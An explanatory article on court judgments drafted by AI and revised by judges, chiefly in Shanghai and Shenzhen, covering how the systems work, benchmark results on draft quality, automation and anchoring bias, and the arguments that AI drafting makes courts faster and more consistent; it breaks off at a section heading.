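# Court judgments drafted by AI and revised by judges

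## What an AI-drafted judgment is

An AI-drafted judgment is a court decision that an AI system drafted in whole or in part and a judge then revised and signed. Chinese courts have gone furthest with AI drafting. In Shenzhen, a city of about 18 million people, the courts' own system had helped write 678,000 court documents by the end of August 2026, according to a white paper on the city's courts cited in *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026).

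Heavy caseloads push courts towards AI drafting. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares Brazil, China and the United States, reports that the average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or between eight and nine every working day. In China, the number of cases has grown about thirtyfold since 1978, while the number of judges has grown about threefold. Many of the resulting judgments are nearly identical. Supporters of AI drafting expect it to make courts faster and more consistent, so that like cases receive like outcomes whichever judge or court hears them. Others accept it only once the judge has decided the case, and some hold that judges must write their own reasons however good the software becomes.

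### The parts of a judgment and who writes them

A civil judgment usually has four parts after the names of the parties. The facts record what each side claimed and what the court found to have happened. The issues are the points the court has to settle. The reasons explain why the facts and the law lead to the result. The order gives the result: who must pay whom, how much and by when. In a Chinese judgment, the reasons open with the set phrase 本院认为 ("this court holds").

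In a hypothetical loan dispute, Ms Chen lent Mr Li 100,000 yuan on a signed note. During the year he transferred 30,000 yuan to her, then stopped paying. He says the transfer repaid part of the loan. She says it paid for a scooter he bought from her. She also wants 12,000 yuan for the cost of pursuing the debt, and the law in this example lets the judge award any reasonable amount. The facts are the note, the transfer and the two accounts of it. The issues are what the 30,000 yuan was for and how much pursuing the debt should have cost. The order will be for 70,000 or 100,000 yuan, plus costs, and the reasons have to explain how the facts lead to that order.

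Even before AI, judges did not always write their whole judgments themselves. In American federal courts, law clerks, mostly recent graduates who work for a judge for a year or two, often write the first draft of an opinion. Chinese judges have assistants who may draft documents under their direction, and court clerks who keep the record of the hearing. English trial judges mostly write their own judgments. Draft judgments, meaning full or partial texts of a decision that the judge has not yet approved, therefore predate AI, as does the worry about who really wrote them. A law clerk, though, can explain to the judge why she left a fact out of the draft.

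### The loan case under three arrangements

The lightest use of AI is polishing. The judge writes the whole judgment, finding that the 30,000 yuan was a repayment and ordering Mr Li to pay the remaining 70,000 yuan plus 5,000 in costs. The system then corrects the grammar, cuts repetition and puts the text into the court's format. The judge still needs to check the edits, because they can change the meaning. For example, changing "Ms Chen has not shown that she sold a scooter" to "Ms Chen did not sell a scooter" turns a failure of proof into a finding of fact.

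In judge-first drafting, the judge decides the outcome and the AI writes reasons for it. The judge hears both sides, concludes that the transfer was a repayment, and enters her findings and the result. The system then writes the passage connecting the findings to the result. It explains that the note proves the loan, the bank record proves the transfer, no document supports the scooter story, and the law on repayment leads to the result. She then revises the passage. In *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), Liu Zhuang says Shenzhen's judges typically work this way. Liu is a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the system since its early days.

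In draft-first drafting, the AI proposes an outcome or a text before the judge has decided. Here the system receives the complaint, the defence, the bank records and the transcript, and produces a judgment that accepts the scooter story and awards Ms Chen 100,000 yuan plus 9,000 in costs. The judge may sign, change or discard it, but she has read it before making up her mind.

Real systems are not always purely draft-first or judge-first. Liu's sequence starts from a *preliminary* decision by the judge, which could be a settled conclusion or little more than a hunch. The system also summarises the facts and picks out the issues from the case file. A judge who reads that summary first may be working draft-first on the facts and judge-first on the reasons in the same judgment. If the summary leaves out the scooter, it matters less whether she or the machine handled the reasons first.

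All three arrangements can also produce the same signed text, so Mr Li cannot tell from reading it which one was used. This matters for perceived fairness, which is whether litigants and the public regard a procedure as fair, apart from whether its results are right. He might accept losing to a judge who had weighed his story but resent losing to one who had only approved an AI draft, even if he owed the money in both cases.

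### Language models, retrieval and fabricated citations

A large language model is an AI system, trained on a great deal of text, that writes new text in response to an instruction. It builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from likely continuations. The choice is partly random, so the same instruction can produce slightly different reasons for a judgment each time, which Ferrari and colleagues regard as a particular difficulty for courts. They distinguish these generative systems from older predictive ones, which sort cases and estimate outcomes from past data. Software for drafting judgments is older than large language models. China's national case-reference scheme, which began in 2015, included programs that generated draft judgments.

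A model can also produce a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a case or quotation that the model has invented. An invented case can have a convincing name and number. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) includes an American judge's account of a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI's version were fake.

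The usual remedy is retrieval, which means finding statutes and past cases in a database and giving them to the model. For the loan case, the system would look up the provisions on repayment and interest and place their wording next to the judge's instruction, so that the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. Results from LawBench, a Chinese set of tests for legal AI, show why this is needed. Sprick notes in *AI for China's Courts* that the models did remarkably well there at predicting criminal sentences but much worse at citing the specific article of law that applied. Liu told 第一财经 that, with retrieval, the risk of invented content in Shenzhen is already very low. He adds that Chinese courts have the easier task, because their reasons rest on statutes and do not cite earlier cases.

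Retrieval addresses the problem of sources that do not exist, but it is weaker against real sources that the model misreads. Jaitley and colleagues make the same point about American research tools, where a wrong summary of a genuine case is harder to eliminate than a fake case. A genuine provision on late interest that has no bearing on Mr Li's note will pass any check that only confirms the provision exists.

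Chinese courts use the same databases for similar-case recommendation, which finds past cases like the present one and shows how other judges decided them. They also use them for deviation warnings, which signal that a proposed decision differs from those in similar cases. Both functions are meant to keep decisions consistent and can reach the judge while she is still deciding the case, but neither writes the reasons for her decision.

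### Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias

Suppose the draft-first text in the loan case says that Mr Li labelled his transfer "scooter", but the bank record in the file shows no label. The system has been right about such details for months, so the judge does not open the record, and the error goes into the judgment. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

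A judge who checks everything can still be affected by anchoring, which is the influence of a first number or proposal on a later decision. The draft awards 9,000 yuan in costs. She carefully goes through every receipt, decides the figure is too generous and cuts it to 7,500. Had she started from the receipts alone, she would have arrived at 5,000. An anchor can also come from a person, and Ms Chen's own demand for 12,000 yuan pushes the figure up too.

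Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour what supports a view one already holds, and it can affect a judge who has seen no draft. For example, a judge who left the hearing sure that Mr Li was honest might read his message thanking Ms Chen for the scooter as small talk about a gift, and move on. Judge-first drafting could make this worse, because the judge then asks the system to justify her result and receives a fluent, orderly argument that she was right. Liu and his fellow researchers call this possibility an "echo of bias". Liu told 第一财经 that it is a researcher's worry, a hypothesis that does not yet have enough evidence behind it.

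The three problems need different remedies. Comparing the draft with the file line by line catches the false label on the transfer. To keep the machine's figure from influencing her on the 9,000 yuan, the judge would have to write down her own figure first. Neither precaution tests her faith in Mr Li, but she might test it by asking the system to write the best judgment it can for Ms Chen, and reading it. Deciding the outcome before the AI drafts the judgment therefore prevents an AI's proposed outcome from influencing the judge, but leaves the other two problems largely unsolved, since a judge can neglect to check machine-written reasons as easily as a machine-written result.

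### China from 2017 to 2026

The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford dates China's use of AI in criminal justice to 2006. The better-known history begins in 2017, when Shanghai's courts, prosecutors and police began developing the "206" system for criminal cases with the technology company iFlytek. The system mainly handled evidence and predated large language models. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest, issued the opinion that contains the assistive principle, under which AI may assist a trial but the judge decides and bears responsibility.

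Generative drafting came to Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, the following year. In the second half of 2023, the city's intermediate court tried a system on financial loans, labour disputes and housing leases, which are common and fairly standard cases. The system drafted judgments from the electronic case file and a store of legal knowledge. The court estimated that the drafts were 70% complete and that the passages on the parties and the facts were over 95% accurate, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings*. The court planned to try the system on harder cases next.

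These are the court's own numbers, and "70% complete" could mean either that the judge keeps seven words in ten or that the system fills seven of ten required sections and leaves the reasons blank. The second would be a much smaller achievement. Two years later in Kunshan, a smaller city under Suzhou's administration, a judge used AI to generate more than 70 percent of a draft judgment after a hearing about a property company's duty to keep residents safe. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) presented the case as a glimpse of future justice. We can't tell from the percentage whether the judge had decided the case before she generated the text.

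Shenzhen launched its system on 28 June 2024, at first for civil and commercial cases and later for administrative and criminal ones. On 15 November 2024, the Supreme People's Court unveiled Faxin, a large language model for legal work. Its database holds 320 million laws, judgments, articles and other items, according to Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024), and its developers expected the model to speed up judicial paperwork. Faxin is a general model on which others can build legal tools, not a drafting system like Shenzhen's.

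The national pilot followed in 2026. The Supreme People's Court built the functions of Shenzhen's system into the case-handling platform that all Chinese courts share. By September 23, intermediate and basic courts in 11 provinces were trying them out, according to *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (百姓关注, 2026), a post by a public channel of Guizhou's broadcaster. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports plans for dozens more cities. The rules were still in draft in November 2026, when the top court was consulting scholars, lawyers and ministries on them, according to its notice of the meetings, *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (最高人民法院, 2026).

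Sprick cites an official 2023 report that 98% of Chinese courts use generative AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with a drafting pilot in only 23 courts three years later, unless it includes far simpler software, such as programs that fill in standard forms. The pilot, together with the local systems in cities like Shenzhen and Suzhou, is a better guide to how far drafting by large language models has spread.

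### Using AI and drafting with it

Judges in other countries also use AI without drafting judgments with it. Choi (2026) reports that South Korea's Supreme Court is piloting a generative AI tool that finds legal materials and answers questions, with users responsible for checking each answer. Case summaries and analysis of the issues are planned. A Korean judge who uses the tool still writes the judgment.

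In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues sent a survey to 502 US federal judges picked at random from 1,738, and 112 replied. Of these, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though according to the legal technology site LawNext, only 5.4% did so daily and another 17% weekly. Legal research was by far the most common use, at 30%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about uses, only two (1.8%) used AI to draft documents that go into the case record, such as orders and opinions, and three (2.7%) used it to edit them.

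Because so few judges replied, the overall figures could be off by about nine percentage points either way, and judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also interpreted the word "use" loosely. Fifteen judges who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had reported a few questions earlier that they used one of the listed tools at least rarely.

A better reason to treat the 1.8% as a floor is that it counts only what judges do themselves, and in American chambers a clerk often writes the first draft. Several judges did not know whether their staff used AI, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report such use than to exaggerate it. In 2025, two federal judges acknowledged that staff had used AI to help draft court orders that turned out to contain errors, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters.

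## How the Shanghai and Shenzhen systems work

Shanghai built its 206 system to catch mistakes in criminal cases, while Shenzhen's system was built to help judges work through case files and write their reasons. Both official names contain the word "assist" (辅助), so people can easily mistake Shanghai's older software for a drafting tool like Shenzhen's.

### Evidence checks in the 206 system

The number 206 refers to 6 February 2017, when two senior Communist Party officials visited the Shanghai High People's Court and told it to build software for criminal cases. *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* (Cui, 2017) describes the result. Cui Yadong was the court's president, so he is describing his own court's work. He wanted to stop errors from persisting through a case, which happens when a flaw in the police evidence passes to the prosecutor and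 then to the court without anyone rechecking it.

Until then, police, prosecutors and courts had kept their case data separate. The 206 system put the data on one platform, where each electronic case file moves from police to prosecutors to courts. By the end of June 2017, its database held 16.95 million items. About 16 million were past judgments, and most of the rest were provisions of law. To make each new file comparable, the software picks out the time, place, people, acts and consequences, according to the law professor Ma Changshan in *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice* (Wang, 2019).

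The system then compares the file with a checklist of the evidence needed for that crime. Officials wrote separate lists for opening the case, arresting a suspect, closing the investigation, prosecuting and holding the trial. They drew on Shanghai's 591 homicide cases from the previous five years, according to China Daily's *Technology in the interest of justice* (2017). By October 2017 they had finished the lists for seven crimes, including murder, theft and telecom fraud, with 1,039 points to check.

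The software checks each piece of evidence separately, then checks whether the pieces are consistent with one another. For example, if a burglary suspect tells police on Monday that he climbed through a window and on Thursday that he had a key, the system marks the contradiction, and a person has to find out which story is true. He Fan, a Supreme People's Court official, gave examples of the system's prompts in remarks reported by Yicai Global in July 2017. Police who want to arrest a suspect are shown which key evidence is missing, and a prosecutor about to bring charges might be shown that 80% of similar cases never went to prosecution.

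A Shanghai police officer claimed in 2019 that the software made it impossible to fake evidence or leave it out, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*. A checklist can show that a document is missing, but it is much worse at catching a false confession that is complete, signed and consistent. By October 2017, the system had taken in 65 cases with 20,192 pieces of evidence in its trial run and found 48 flaws, or about one in every 420 pieces. Without an independent count of the flaws, nobody can tell whether the police worked carefully or the software missed a lot.

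In January 2019, the Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate People's Court became the first to use the system formally at a hearing. The system transcribed the proceedings, labelled each speaker by role and displayed evidence on the courtroom screens in response to spoken commands, according to Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant*. The court's president also said it helped the judge to "ascertain facts", which overstates what transcription and display do.

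### Similar cases, sentences and warnings

The 206 system recommends similar cases by matching past cases to the features of the new one. To predict sentences, it takes from each old criminal judgment the punishment the law allows, the benchmark for that kind of offence, the sentence the judge gave and the circumstances that raised or lowered it. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, a program trained on this data then recommends a sentence for the new case. Some Chinese courts use simpler software for offences such as drunk driving. The judge ticks the blood alcohol level and the damage done, and the software shows the average sentence in similar past cases, which the judge is free to ignore.

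The deviation warning comes last. He Fan described a judge who has written a judgment and uploaded it. The system compares it with past cases and might report that it differs from nearly 85% of similar ones in her court and the courts above it. It then prompts her to choose whether to go ahead. If she does, her decision stands for the moment, but the system sends the judgment to the presiding judge for discussion. A platform in Jiangsu province calculates how far the actual sentence is from the predicted one and gives a warning when the gap passes a fixed threshold.

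With one possible exception, none of these functions writes any part of a judgment. The judge He Fan describes writes her own judgment before the system compares it with anything. The possible exception is "document generation", which Cui lists between sentencing reference and the transfer of electronic files without specifying the documents. Police and prosecutors also use the system, so it could produce arrest requests or notices, and software from 2017 would most likely have filled in templates. The entry is therefore weak evidence that the 206 system writes a court's reasons.

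Press reports also made the early system look more like a tool for judges than it was. Yicai Global counted 25 pilot courts, but Cui's figures, which also total 25, are six courts, six prosecutors' offices and 13 police units. Wu and Lin (2025), in *Access to technology, access to justice*, have since studied how the system works in practice in three settings.

### Shanghai's plans for drafting

The Shanghai High People's Court now also wants software that writes judgments. Its *上海"数字法院"（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求* is a specification for companies bidding to build it. The document is undated but cites a policy of February 2025, and it gives the winning bidder 12 months to deliver. It therefore shows what the court wants, and judges may not have all of the software yet.

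For a civil case, the software would choose a template, pull the facts from the complaint, the defence, the evidence and the transcript, and write the judgment section by section. In a bank loan dispute, the sections include the findings of fact, the reasons and the order. The judge could edit the text or tell the software to rewrite a paragraph. A criminal version would cover nine offences, including dangerous driving, theft and fraud.

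The software would also track the case's progress and the judge's actions in the system, predict the likely outcome and match a draft to it. An AI assistant would then prompt the judge to confirm that outcome. This is draft-first drafting, because the judge would see the predicted outcome before entering her own decision. She may already have made up her mind by then, and a case over an unpaid credit card bill may leave little to decide.

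The plans also specify how the software would make recommendations. For three offences (dangerous driving, assaulting a police officer and obstructing an official), it would calculate a base sentence, adjust it for circumstances such as surrender or a previous record, and suggest a range that takes account of what the prosecutor asked for. For the last two, it would also assess whether the defendant might be innocent and warn of how the public might react, though public reaction seems irrelevant to calculating a punishment. To recommend similar cases, the software would score each past case and show the judge only those with at least 70 points.

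Warnings would also come earlier under the court's specification for supervision software, *上海"数字法院"（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求*. Prompts would start when a case is filed, whereas in He Fan's example the warning came after the judge had finished writing. An early warning can influence a judge's view as she forms it, rather than making her reconsider it afterwards, so the change in timing could matter more than any change in the software's accuracy.

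### A loan case in Shenzhen

Shenzhen's system covers a case from beginning to end. Suppose Ms Chen sues Mr Li there over the 100,000 yuan loan. *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat, 2025) describes four modules that her case would go through and a fifth that monitors progress. The filing module helps the court check that her claim meets the conditions for acceptance, such as a definite demand against a named defendant.

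The next module processes the case file, which contains Ms Chen's complaint, Mr Li's defence and the evidence from both sides. The model turns these papers into structured text, summarises the facts and lists the issues. This may be the step where AI is most useful to a careful judge. 第一财经 reports that a senior judge who handles complicated company disputes told Liu that the AI does not forget facts, whereas he could write down every fact in a case and still overlook some of them.

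Before the hearing, the system drafts questions for the judge to ask. In Ms Chen's case, it might suggest asking her for the scooter's papers. The court thinks the questions help less experienced judges most. During the hearing, the system records what each side says and analyses it in real time. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, recalled a case in which it flagged inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates, according to Xinhua's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. She asked about them, and a long-running dispute ended in a single hearing. This is only one case, from a judge who likes the system, but it shows how the software can affect which facts come out before anyone asks it to draft a judgment.

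The judge then enters her decision, and the module drafts the judgment from that decision and the key information she has confirmed. In *How do judges use large language models?*, a case study that also reports an experiment with judges, Liu and Li (2024) consider this judge-first drafting the typical pattern.

If she enters 70,000 yuan plus costs, the model writes reasons for treating the transfer as a repayment. If she had entered 100,000 yuan, it would have had to write reasons supporting the scooter sale from the same file. Its reasons therefore can't serve as a second opinion on her decision. As a separate check, the system compares the materials and prompts the judge to settle any points that look doubtful herself.

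The judge can change any part of the draft, and the system records corrections. Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, told Xinhua that the whole process is traceable. The same records could show how much judges rewrite, including whether they change so little that the revision is mostly a formality.

Liu expects this division of work to last at least ten years. He argues that AI cannot yet decide what happened in a case, and that Chinese law would hold the judge responsible even if it could. The legal argument is stronger, because the technical limit may not last. In 2026, the court also added an agent, a program that plans its own steps, to answer judges' questions from the case file. A judge could ask it when Mr Li sent the money, but she could also ask which side's account of the transfer is more convincing. If the agent answers that second question, she will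 have read its assessment before entering her own.

Liu found that judges who handle small loan claims had little interest in the system, because their cases seldom need complicated reasoning. One judge thought it was of little use in very simple or very complex cases, although some company-law judges already use it to write reasons in complex ones. The judge in Ms Chen's case might well write the three paragraphs without it.

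### The Shenzhen model and Faxin

Work on Shenzhen's system began in 2023. The intermediate court worked with an AI company and assigned 11 judges to the project full time. Liu told 第一财经 that their role was similar to a product manager's at a technology company. The team started from a leading Chinese language model and trained it further on statutes, judicial interpretations, published judgments, legal scholarship and a national collection of judges' questions and answers. At launch, the model was about the size of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and its training data contained about two trillion Chinese characters. The team has updated the model several times since.

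How Shenzhen's system relates to Faxin, the Supreme People's Court's own legal model, is less clear. The Blavatnik School of Government describes a national platform with the same 320 million legal items as Faxin, and reports that the first version of Shenzhen's system ran on the top court's model. But Shenzhen's system was in use almost five months before the top court unveiled Faxin, and Liu describes a different starting point. Xinhua mentions a link to the top court's database rather than its model. Shenzhen may have used an unreleased version of Faxin, but it more likely built its own model and drew on the national data.

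Faxin can also do different jobs in different courts. It is a language model that can generate text, summarise files and pick out their main points. In Shanghai's specification, it assesses how similar two cases are, so there it would recommend cases rather than write text. A tool with almost the same name, Faxin Zhitui, serves the high court of Inner Mongolia. It generates a report on a case, covering similar cases, relevant law and other lawsuits between the same parties, but this report is not a draft judgment.

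### How far Shenzhen's system has spread

The system assists with 85 procedures, from registering a case to producing the final documents. By late 2024, Shenzhen's courts had used it in 95% of their civil, commercial and administrative cases, according to Xinhua. By March 2025, it had carried out 4.74 million instructions, processed the files of 170,000 cases and helped to write 160,000 documents. That is about 28 instructions per case file, so judges and their staff were doing more than asking once for a draft.

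By September 2026, the system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to 百姓关注. The system offers 85 procedures, so a case may count as assisted even if the system only checked the filing or summarised the papers. Many cases also end in a settlement or withdrawal, without a judgment. The published totals do not show in how many cases the model wrote the reasons, which is the most important number for the argument about AI drafting.

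In September 2026, 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing the system's functions in the national pilot, the same number of courts as in June. The top court plans to expand the pilot and then extend the system nationwide, but Liu expects this to be expensive. Some courts in central and western China have lighter caseloads and less need for the system. Some still work largely on paper, so a model that reads electronic files is of little use to them until someone scans their files.

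Computing power is another constraint. Experts told Xinhua in 2024 that Shenzhen had enough to assist with about 700,000 cases a year, but that training models for many different kinds of case would be harder. Officials from 20 countries, including Brazil, Singapore and Vietnam, have visited Shenzhen to study the system.

### Scoring drafts against real judgments

The most detailed evidence of the drafts' quality comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with known answers, because counts of cases and documents do not measure quality. *JuDGE* (Su, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from published Chinese criminal judgments. A model is given only the section that sets out the facts the court found and must write the whole judgment, which is then compared with the real one. Two law students checked each published judgment, and the researchers kept those that both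 considered sound. This left 2,505 judgments covering 142 offences, with 2,004 for training models and 501 for testing them.

Su and colleagues score each draft on its penalties, its charges, the articles of criminal law it cites and its similarity to the real text. For a prison term or a fine, the formula is:

score = 1 − |predicted − actual| ÷ the larger of the two

In one example, a man received 14 months in prison for cheating someone out of 81,000 yuan by promising medical help for the victim's father. A draft that gave him 10 months would score 1 − 4/14, or 0.71. The F1 score for charges and articles of law falls both when a draft omits something required and when it adds something wrong. If a draft is so badly laid out that the scoring program cannot find the sentence, it gets zero for that part.

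| Model and method (*JuDGE*, 2025) | Prison term | Fine | Charges | Articles cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no extra training | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Same model, trained on real judgments | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Same model, trained and given retrieval | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| LexiLaw-6B, no extra training | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

Naming the crime was fairly easy, but sentencing was much harder. For the man who received 14 months, a score of 0.68 corresponds to a draft sentence of either about nine and a half months or almost 21. Part of that gap is legitimate discretion, since another judge could lawfully have chosen a different term. Citing an irrelevant article of law or leaving out a relevant one is harder to excuse. Retrieval improved some models' citations but did not help this one once it had trained on real judgments. Retrieval is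 also limited by the search tool, which placed only 83% of the right articles among its first ten results.

A draft can sound much like a judgment and contain almost no correct law. Without extra training, LexiLaw, a model made for legal work, cited almost no correct articles, yet its reasons scored 0.73 on one of the two measures of similarity to the real ones. The best version of Qwen in the table scored 0.85 on the same measure.

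JuDGE differs from the work in Shenzhen in two important ways. In Shenzhen the judge chooses the outcome, so a model's poor judgment about sentencing does less harm and its citations matter more. But JuDGE starts from facts that a court has already settled, while Ms Chen and Mr Li still disagree about a scooter. The models tested were also small and well behind the best of their time, so current models should do better.

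### Errors that carry over from stage to stage

*JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the parties' dispute. The main part of the test, presented in July 2026, consists of 1,000 claims over traffic accidents. A model works through nine tasks in four stages: naming the type of claim, identifying the issues, writing the reasons and deciding the result. Writing the reasons includes choosing the relevant facts, laws and articles. Deciding the result includes calculating compensation, and an answer within 10% of the court's figure counts as correct.

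In the first version of the test, the researchers give the model the right answers from all earlier stages before each new task, so a mistake about the issues can't affect its reasons. The table shows scores on the simplest cases for six of the ten models. The last column shows the product of the scores for all nine tasks.

| Model (*JurisBench*, July 2026) | Issues | Articles cited | Reasons | Compensation | Result | All nine multiplied |
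|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 5.0% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.8% |

The models in JurisBench score about the same on the reasons they write, but their scores for citing the right articles range from 0.08 to 0.54. This is consistent with the LexiLaw result. However, the models had to cite articles without being given the text of the statutes, which Shenzhen's retrieval would supply.

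Chen and colleagues ran the second version, which removes the help, on Gemini-3 Pro and Qwen3-Instruct. Each model had to build on its own earlier answers, and a score of zero at any stage ended the case. Most cases ended early, and even those that reached the last task had an average combined score of 7.2% for Gemini and 5.1% for Qwen. Of Gemini's first failures, 50.6% came at identifying the issues. Qwen more often failed at the next step, picking out the facts that mattered (37.4%). A model that gets the dispute wrong can still write a well-organised judgment, so an early error is hard to notice at the end.

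These percentages understate how well the models would do in a courtroom. Multiplying nine scores produces a small number even when each is respectable. One of the nine tasks is to name the appeal court, which any court's template already contains. That task accounted for 22.5% of Qwen's first failures, and leaving it out raises Gemini's 7.9% in the table to about 12%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. The test also covers only traffic accident disputes.

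In Shenzhen, a judge who corrects the summary and the list of issues before asking for reasons gives the model the kind of help it had in the first version of the test. If she confirms them without reading them, the model builds on its own mistakes, as it did in the second version. A judge with only ten minutes to check Ms Chen's file would do better to spend them on the list of issues than on the wording of the reasons.

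## The view that AI drafting makes courts faster and more consistent

Supporters of AI drafting can accept that the drafts contain mistakes, since a judge has to correct and sign them. They compare AI-assisted courts with today's courts, where litigants wait for overworked judges and two people with the same claim can get different results.

The leaders of Shenzhen's courts are the best-known supporters. Zheng reports that a vice-president of the city's intermediate court said its trial of the system had "provided a practical answer" to whether courts could use AI in adjudication. In Shanghai, Cui argued as early as 2017 that AI would free judges from repetitive work and reduce "different judgment of the same case". Bruno Dubeux, chief legal counsel to the state government of Rio de Janeiro, visited the Shenzhen court in September 2026 and praised the system, telling the local news outlet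 第一现场 that AI could spare judges repetitive work and make trials faster. In the United States, the lawyer Ehrlich argues in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026) that in routine cases AI "may actually improve the quality and consistency of judicial decisions".

### The argument from speed

The argument has four premises:

1. Delay itself harms litigants.
2. Much of a judge's time goes on routine writing.
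3. A machine can do that writing, and checking its text takes less time than writing it.
4. The judge spends the time saved on hard cases, or decides more cases.

Supporters conclude that AI drafting gets people their judgments sooner without neglecting the cases that need thought. The premise that most needs evidence is that having a machine do the writing actually saves time.

Few people dispute that delay does harm. If Ms Chen waits a year for a judgment, she goes without her money in the meantime, and Mr Li may have nothing left to pay her with. A defendant in custody loses far more. In 2025, China's courts cleared 10,176 cases that had lasted more than two years or had kept a defendant in custody without a decision, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report (2026). But the time a judge spends writing causes only part of any delay. Ms Chen may also be waiting for the court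 to find Mr Li and serve him with her claim.

The claim about routine writing is harder to assess, because supporters tend to describe the burden without measuring it. The white paper that 吴 reports on lists drafting with sorting facts, checking evidence and looking up the law. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide to AI agents that Meng Tianyi and Liu Zhuang wrote for a group including the Shenzhen court, gives other examples of repetitive work that agents could do, such as serving documents, entering data and answering simple queries in batches. A court could automate all of these tasks while its judges still wrote their own reasons. The speed argument therefore supports AI-written reasons only if writing them takes up much of a judge's day.

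Supporters have a plausible case that a machine can do the writing, since many Chinese judgments follow a template and concern familiar disputes. According to China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025), Shenzhen's system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. Leng (2025), in *AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace*, describes a civil case in Hangzhou in which the judge studied an AI system's analysis of the file, opened an online hearing and reached a verdict 20 minutes later. A language model wrote the judgment, which the judge reviewed, signed and emailed to the parties.

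In both examples, the important figure is how long the judge spent checking. A draft produced in five minutes saves almost no time if it takes 50 minutes to check properly, and checking it in two minutes may save time but harm the litigants. Ehrlich concedes that courts want AI because they are short of time, and that a judge who is too busy to write a draft may also be too busy to verify one.

The last premise combines two different benefits. Cui hoped that judges would use the time they saved for complex reasoning and exercising discretion, and Shenzhen's white paper predicts that they will. But Shenzhen's published figures mostly measure the number of cases handled. Judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three every working day, up by 249 cases per judge from the year before. The white paper credits other reforms as well as AI.

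If judges worked the same hours in both years, the average time they had for each case fell by a third. They would still have more time to think about each case than before if the system saved more than a third of the work, but less time if it saved less. Deciding more cases benefits the people in the queue, but Cui described a different benefit, and court managers choose between the two when they set judges' targets. The top court seems aware of the danger. Participants in its November 2026 consultations agreed that courts must put quality first and never pursue efficiency one-sidedly, according to the court's notice of the meetings.

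### The argument from consistency

This argument also has four premises:

1. Courts should treat like cases alike.
2. Judges and regions now differ for reasons the law does not recognise.
3. A shared system gives every court the same law and comparable cases.
4. Judges who work from the same materials reach more similar outcomes.

Supporters conclude that the system will make rulings more consistent. That depends on judges who are given the same materials reaching similar decisions, which needs evidence because some may not read the materials and others may draw different lessons from them.

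The argument is appealing because inconsistency between courts can be unfair. If a court in the next city hears a case identical to Ms Chen's and accepts the scooter story that her own court rejected, she is 30,000 yuan worse off because of where she sued. But some differences are justified. If lawyers charge more in Shenzhen than in a small town, the reasonable cost of pursuing a debt should differ too, and a system that pulled both courts towards the national average would treat unlike cases alike.

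Cui attributes unjustified differences partly to judges' individual habits of mind and partly to favouritism, to which he thinks AI is immune because it is "without material desires and feelings". Corruption is a real problem. In 2025 the authorities punished 995 local court staff and nine Supreme People's Court staff for abusing trial or enforcement powers. But AI drafting alone does not prevent bribery, because a judge who enters the result she was bribed to reach gets competent reasons for it, just as an honest judge would. To expose her, someone would have to compare her decisions with those in similar cases.

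Under judge-first drafting, the model writes reasons for whatever outcome the judge has chosen, so two judges who disagree about the scooter will receive well-written judgments that look more alike but still reach different outcomes. Outcomes can converge only if the system influences the judge before she decides, by recommending similar cases, giving an early warning or proposing a result. Supporters who promise both consistent outcomes and a judge who decides first are therefore relying on case recommendations and warnings, which courts could adopt without having AI draft the reasons.

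Ehrlich is more willing to let AI write the first draft. He describes a California appeals court in Riverside that sends the parties a tentative opinion, probably written mostly by a research attorney, a month or two before oral argument. The lawyers then try to show the judges where it is wrong. Ehrlich imagines an AI writing the tentative opinion and the court telling the parties so. The draft could still anchor the judges, but the parties, who know the case best and have the strongest motive to find errors, would see it in time to challenge it, which Ms Chen and Mr Li cannot do if the draft goes only to the judge.

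He also limits his claim about consistency to cases that settled rules can resolve. When the law leaves a judge to choose between competing values, he expects judges to keep reaching different answers because their values differ. He also wants a human judge available for cases that look routine but whose correct answer seems unjust, since an AI will not feel that anything is wrong.

### Why the arguments carry weight in China

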